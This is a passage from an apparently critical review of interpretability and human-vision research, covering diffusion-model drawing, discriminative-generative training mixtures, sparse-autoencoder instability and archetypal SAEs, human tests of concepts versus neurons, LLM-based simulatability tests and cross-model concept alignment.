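Boutin had been comparing people and models on a different task, one-shot drawing. A model is given one drawing of something it was not trained on and has to produce new versions that are recognisable but not copies. In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Boutin, Fel and colleagues found that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, came closer to human drawings than two older kinds of generative model. The diffusion models still fell short of people in combining originality with recognisability.

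The researchers also ran an online experiment to find which parts of a drawing people need to recognise it, and compared the results with importance maps from the diffusion models. People relied on fewer, more localised features than the models did. Boutin and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains the remaining gap, but the comparison alone can't show that it does.

A year later, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, tested six ways of organising the compressed representation in which a diffusion model works. Two of them brought both the model's drawings and its importance maps closer to people's, and the researchers concluded that the gap was "almost closed". That conclusion calls for caution, partly because the main human drawings came from Quick, Draw!, a game in which people have 20 seconds to draw a named object. The players had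 seen objects such as phones and clocks all their lives, while the model had a single example to work from.

### A scale from discriminative to generative

Boutin and Serre jointly supervised *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study that combines Boutin's interests in generative models and human vision. Discriminative training teaches a network to label images, and generative training teaches it which images are likely. Researchers have long debated which kind of training produces more human-like vision, but they have usually compared networks that also differ in design or training data.

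Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the design and data fixed on each benchmark. They used a joint energy-based model, an ordinary classifier whose class scores have a second use. If *f*(*x*)[*y*] is the score of class *y* for image *x*, the usual formula turns the scores into label probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*). The sum of their exponentials also serves as a measure of how likely the image itself is:

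$$p(x) \propto \sum_y \exp\left(f(x)[y]\right)$$

Training maximises a weighted mixture of the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The factor *c* keeps the two terms comparable in strength. At α = 0 the network learns only to label images, and at α = 1 it learns only which images are likely. The researchers trained networks at eleven values of α, in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

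| Benchmark | Best α | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which distorted image patch is closer to the original | 0.6 | 83% agreement |
| Judging how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 | Correlation of 1 (theoretical maximum) |
| Matching the spread of people's labels for ambiguous images | 0.8 | Cross-entropy of 0.55 (lower is better) |
| Making the same errors as people on altered images | 0.5–0.6 | Error consistency of 0.39 |
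| Classifying by shape when shape and texture conflict | 0.5–0.6 | 96% by shape |
| Matching ClickMe maps | 0.3 | 1 |

The networks that best matched people were always between the extremes, but they were not always close to people. The best mixed networks classified by shape nearly 70% of the time, about 26 percentage points below people. On altered images, large image generators such as Stable Diffusion made errors more like people's than the mixed networks did. The researchers show most of the other scores, including those for ClickMe, only in graphs.

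The best score on all six benchmarks came from a setting between the extremes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nine of the eleven settings are intermediate, so random scores would produce the same result about 30% of the time. The shape result is also doubtful, because reliance on shape rose steadily with α and the researchers call the score at α = 1 unreliable, since that network never learned to assign labels. The same problem should affect the two other benchmarks that depend on labels, so a purely generative network had little chance of scoring best on any of these three.

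The gloss result is stronger because the researchers trained a separate classifier on the generative network's activations. A 2021 study had found that a generative model predicted human judgments of gloss better than a discriminative one, but the two models had different designs. When the networks had the same design, the purely discriminative one did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture did best.

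For ClickMe, the heatmaps were scattered at α = 0, concentrated on the object at 0.3 and less focused again at higher values. The researchers suggest that this benchmark favours labelling because people click on what separates one class from another, but they acknowledge coming up with this explanation after seeing the results. These networks worked on compressed images, so the researchers used a technique from Boutin's 2024 drawing study to translate the gradients back into pixels. They report no deletion or insertion tests of the resulting heatmaps. Measuring faithfulness at each value of α would help show whether the network at 0.3 uses more human-like evidence or just has less noisy gradients.

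## Tests and criticisms of concept explanations, 2024–2026

By 2025, sparse autoencoders had become the usual tool for extracting concepts. They train with the same software as other neural networks, so they can learn thousands of concepts from millions of images. The group also adopted them, then had to deal with a serious weakness.

### A different dictionary on every run

Because SAE training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same data can produce very different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose, who are outside the group, reported this in a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured the effect in vision models and proposed a remedy in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). Boutin is fifth of the paper's ten authors.

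They extracted concepts from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and ran the extraction four times with different random seeds. To compare two runs, they matched the concepts in one dictionary, *D*, with those in the other, *D*′:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi}\; \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(D^{\top}\Pi D'\right)$$

Each of the *k* rows of *D* and *D*′ is a concept, scaled to length 1. Π reorders the rows of *D*′ to match those of *D* as well as possible. The result is the average cosine similarity of the matched concepts, which is 1 if both runs found the same directions and 0 if every matched pair is at right angles. Higher values are better, unlike in the 2023 comparison, which measured differences.

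| Method | Stability | Variance in the activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Basic SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE (the new method) | 0.927 | 89.3% |

A TopK SAE keeps only the few largest concept amounts for each input. Semi-NMF and Convex NMF are variants of NMF that can handle negative activations. Both were stable but reconstructed the activations poorly, while the standard SAEs reconstructed them well but were unstable.

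Fel and colleagues interpret a score of 0.54 as meaning that roughly half the concepts reappear in a second run and the other half are new. The same average could also result from every concept changing somewhat. In either case, an engineer who inspects a model after one run may see a shortcut that would not appear in another. In one example, no concept in another run had a similarity above 0.58 to the second most important concept for rabbits.

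### Tying concepts to the data

The remedy limits where concepts can lie. In an ordinary SAE, a dictionary entry can point anywhere in activation space, including directions that no image comes near. The new method builds each entry from real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1,\quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2 \le \delta$$

*C* is a fixed set of anchor points, and each row of *W* contains the weights for averaging those points into a dictionary entry. If the only anchors were (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the entry (3, 1), and every possible entry would lie on the line between the anchors. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. Λ lets each entry move a small distance outside the hull, limited by δ. Training adjusts only *W* and Λ in the dictionary. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical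 method that Cutler and Breiman published in 1994.

Ideally, *C* would contain every activation in the data, but DINOv2 produces more than 250 million of them for ImageNet. The researchers therefore used K-means to sort the activations into 32,000 groups and used the groups' centres. The averages alone reconstructed activations less well than an ordinary SAE, but the small deviations allowed by Λ closed most of the gap.

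Some of the large rise in stability, from 0.54 to 0.93, may come from how the dictionaries start. The paper does not state, even in its appendix, whether the researchers recomputed *C* for each run. In the paper's printed code, each dictionary entry starts as one of the anchor points, and Λ starts at zero. Runs that shared *C* would therefore begin with identical dictionaries, whereas ordinary SAEs begin with different ones. Recomputing *C* for each run, or starting the ordinary SAEs from a shared dictionary, would show how much the starting dictionary matters.

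Entries of the archetypal dictionary also resemble each other more than those of the TopK SAE. The two most similar have a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE, and a few directions dominate the dictionary. The researchers see this as useful structure, but it also makes good matches between runs more likely by chance. They could check this by scoring dictionaries made from random averages of the anchors.

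The paper also proves a limit on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but this limit is too loose to explain the result. Even for identical data, it is at least as large as the greatest possible difference between two dictionaries inside the convex hull.

### Stable concepts can still be wrong

Convex NMF was the most stable method in the table, but it left almost half the variance in the activations unexplained. Because a stable method can repeat the same mistake every time, Fel and colleagues added two tests of whether the concepts are the right ones.

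The first test, which they call plausibility, uses the weights of a classifier's last layer, which give one direction for each class. For each class direction, the test finds the dictionary entry closest in direction and measures how similar the two are. The score is the average similarity over all classes, and 1 means that every class direction has an exact match in the dictionary.

With 32,000 concepts, the best archetypal version scored 0.62 on a ResNet50, compared with 0.31 for a TopK SAE. On a ConvNeXt, the scores were 0.56 and 0.17. But with only 512 concepts on the ConvNeXt, the same archetypal version scored 0.12, below the TopK SAE's 0.17.

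The researchers describe the class weights as the "true" directions, which assumes what the test is supposed to establish. The network uses the "rabbit" weights to score images for that class, but they need not correspond to anything like an ear or a paw. A dictionary with excellent concepts for ears and paws might have no single entry close to them. The test may also favour archetypal dictionaries because late layers group images by class, so averages of activations are likely to line up with the class weights anyway.

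The second test used images the researchers made themselves, so they knew which objects each one contained. They generated pictures of objects such as gems or cocktails and combined four different objects, from a set of 9 to 20, in each image. They checked whether the dictionary had one concept for each object that switched on only when the object was present. Archetypal SAEs were correct 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the vision model, and TopK SAEs 81% to 83%.

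The second figure is worse than it looks because any given object is absent from most images, so a concept that never switched on would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. Simple older techniques did about as well as the standard SAEs, with principal component analysis scoring 80% and Semi-NMF 83% on DINOv2. The archetypal result is the paper's best evidence that its concepts are valid as well as stable. But the researchers set the number of concepts to the number of objects, and nobody knows the right number of concepts for a real network. They also did not repeat the tests on an untrained network, which would show how much of a score comes from the images rather than from what the network has learned.

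### What each method takes for granted

The group's test with combined objects responds to a more general problem. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to find the factors behind its data unless its design contains the right assumptions about them. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that each SAE design assumes a particular geometry of concepts. Fel is a co-author, so this criticism comes partly from inside the group.

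The archetypal SAE relies on the assumption that concepts lie close to real activations. On DINOv2, the average dictionary entry has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with some activation in the data. Fel and colleagues consider this a strength because it keeps concepts grounded in what the network computes. However, each activation describes an image patch, which can contain fur, an ear and grass at once. An entry that nearly copies one activation might represent a kind of patch instead of a single feature, and it could do so in every run.

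Concept explanations also depend on the choice of data, and Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues criticised methods such as TCAV for this in 2023. People who assemble labelled examples of a concept bring their own biases into the explanation. Methods that extract concepts automatically don't need labels, which is one of the main arguments for them, but someone still has to choose the images. Fel and colleagues found that changing 5% or 10% of the dataset made standard SAEs unstable in much the same way as changing the seed.

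### Are concepts easier to recognise than neurons?

An older approach to explaining networks shows the images that most activate each individual neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which dictionary learning should separate. The tests above don't involve people, but a study by Julien Colin, Lore Goetschalckx, Fel, Boutin, Serre and others tested whether this separation makes a difference to them. The study first appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) and was revised as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026).

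The researchers selected 80 neurons from a ResNet50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, ran CRAFT's NMF on the activations and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the direction, and nine that barely activated it. They had to pick which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

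Participants can sometimes complete this task without working out what the neuron responds to. If the first nine images show fish and the other nine show monkeys, they can just pick the new image with a fish. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore took both sets from the same or related classes where they could. A third experiment added synthetic pictures. The researchers recruited 481 people in total and analysed the data from 392.

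| Experiment | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs from similar classes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs and synthetic pictures | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Directions did better in all three experiments, and their advantage was greater in deeper layers of the network. It was largest when the researchers controlled for classes, which suggests that the shortcut did not cause it, though they acknowledge that the control only partly worked. Synthetic pictures did not raise accuracy.

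The directions had a modest advantage over the neurons, and the way each was selected may have contributed to it. The researchers kept the dominant direction from each set of images, while the neurons were meant to be a representative sample. They also report that removing a direction lowered the class score more than removing a neuron. This is less informative than it seems, because a direction usually combines many neurons, so removing it takes away more of the activation.

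Colin and colleagues describe their task as a test of visual coherence, a loose proxy for interpretability, because someone can see that nine images belong together without understanding why the network groups them. Unlike participants in the studies with huskies and foxes, theirs did not have to predict the network's labels. The results concern NMF and may not hold for SAEs.

### Language models in place of people

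Prediction studies with people are expensive, and comparing many methods would take thousands of participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the participants with large language models. Boutin is fourth of the five authors. The paper's classifiers work on text, not images, and sort short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion.

The procedure follows the 2021 heatmap study, except that a language model is given the classifier's answers and then predicts its answers on new texts. Some prompts also include concepts and their importance for each class. Each concept is usually represented by the five words that activate it most. The new texts come without explanations. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars.

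NMF ranked first overall, and SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second. Explanations based on principal component analysis ranked below no explanation at all. At reviewers' suggestion, the researchers also tested the classifier's individual neurons as concepts. Neurons came fourth overall, but they beat SAEs on two of the three language models in a smaller comparison. NMF also beat neurons in the study with images. Ranking below neurons on two models is a poor result for SAEs, but Poché and colleagues point out that they used an older SAE design, so newer ones might do better.

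These rankings are hard to trust because the language models could often do the task without the explanations. When the prompts contained the real class names, explanations made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". The explanations then produced a clear gain. The researchers also acknowledged that there was no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

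ConSim's first author, Poché, later found problems with both versions of the test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which Boutin did not work on, broadly reproduced the ranking with other classifiers and newer language models. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. But given only the class names and a task description, language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

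The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For a classifier that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 71.2%. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, though the gains were small. In the fox task, by contrast, similar classes made explanations useless to people.

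Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers tested a trivial explanation whose only concept is the name of the predicted class. It beat every real concept method, although it reveals only that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. Some of the gain in the original study may therefore have come from concepts that revealed the hidden names. Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline and more of the classifier's errors in future tests. A high score is no longer good evidence that an explanation would help a person, though they do not claim that language models ignore explanations altogether.

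### Do two models use the same concepts?

Matching dictionaries is also a problem between models, where it is harder because their activations lie in different spaces. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), Dhimoila and Picard, with Boutin, Fel and Serre, argue that researchers have used "alignment" to mean two different things.

Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two models' activations for the same photograph, *E*₁ and *E*₂ turn activations into concept amounts, and *D*₂ turns amounts back into the second model's activations. The two properties are:

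$$\text{translation: } D_2(E_1(x_1)) = x_2, \qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_1(x_1) = E_2(x_2)$$

Translation means that the first model's concepts are enough to reconstruct the second model's activations. Concept consistency is stricter. It requires that concept 5, for example, mean the same thing in both models. The two would be equivalent if reconstruction were perfect and each set of activations corresponded to only one set of concept amounts. But SAE dictionaries have more entries than the activation space has dimensions, so different concept amounts can produce the same activations. For example, one model might use concept 5 for "ear" while the other uses concept 12. If the second dictionary contains an ear as both concept 5 and concept 12, translation works even though the concepts do not match.

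To test this, the researchers trained SAEs with different training objectives on three vision models: a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They scored each property by combining several measures, such as whether a classifier built on one model's concepts still works on another's.

| Training goal, in addition to reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
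| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, with 1% of images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Training for one property did little to improve the other. For the SAEs in the last row, only 1% of cases paired the two models' activations for the same photograph. In the rest, training matched only the overall distributions of activations, which achieved almost nothing when no pairs were used.

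A separate experiment checked the scores against human judgment. Participants saw the images that most activated a concept in one model and chose which of two sets came from the matching concept in another model. The odds of a correct choice for concepts with high alignment scores were 1.50 times the odds for concepts with low scores, and 2.75 times the odds for concepts from SAEs trained without an alignment goal. If people were right 60% of the time with low-scoring concepts, the first ratio would put them at about 69% with high-scoring ones.

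This is better validation than most interpretability metrics receive, but the experiment used the average of translation and consistency as its score, so it can't show whether people notice the difference between the two. That difference is the paper's main point. Dhimoila and colleagues also assume that different models learn the same underlying concepts, and they acknowledge that their framework reveals little about concepts that only one model has.

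### From better methods to understandable models

Most of this work compares methods. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, a position paper for a workshop at the computer vision conference ECCV, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that the field has concentrated on building and comparing methods and has largely neglected how interpretable the models themselves are, and whether newer models are more interpretable. Boutin is not an author of the paper.

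They propose using existing tools to compare what different models represent, and measuring whether the people who rely on a model can understand it. By the people who rely on it, they mean independent evaluators, whose judgment trust and certification depend on, rather than experts who confirm what they already expect. Fel's inspection of the railway network shows why this distinction matters, since he suspected the edges of the image before he looked at the network's concepts.

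The second proposal addresses a real gap, which is whether an evaluator with a concept explanation can anticipate a vision model's mistakes. The group's newer experiments asked people to match images, and ConSim asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs, so neither answers that question. The first proposal depends on the paper's view that the tools are now mature, which is harder to accept. If a standard SAE finds substantially different concepts in the same model on a second run, a difference between two models could come from the tool. Researchers would have to repeat the extraction several times on each model and show that the concepts differ more between models than between runs.
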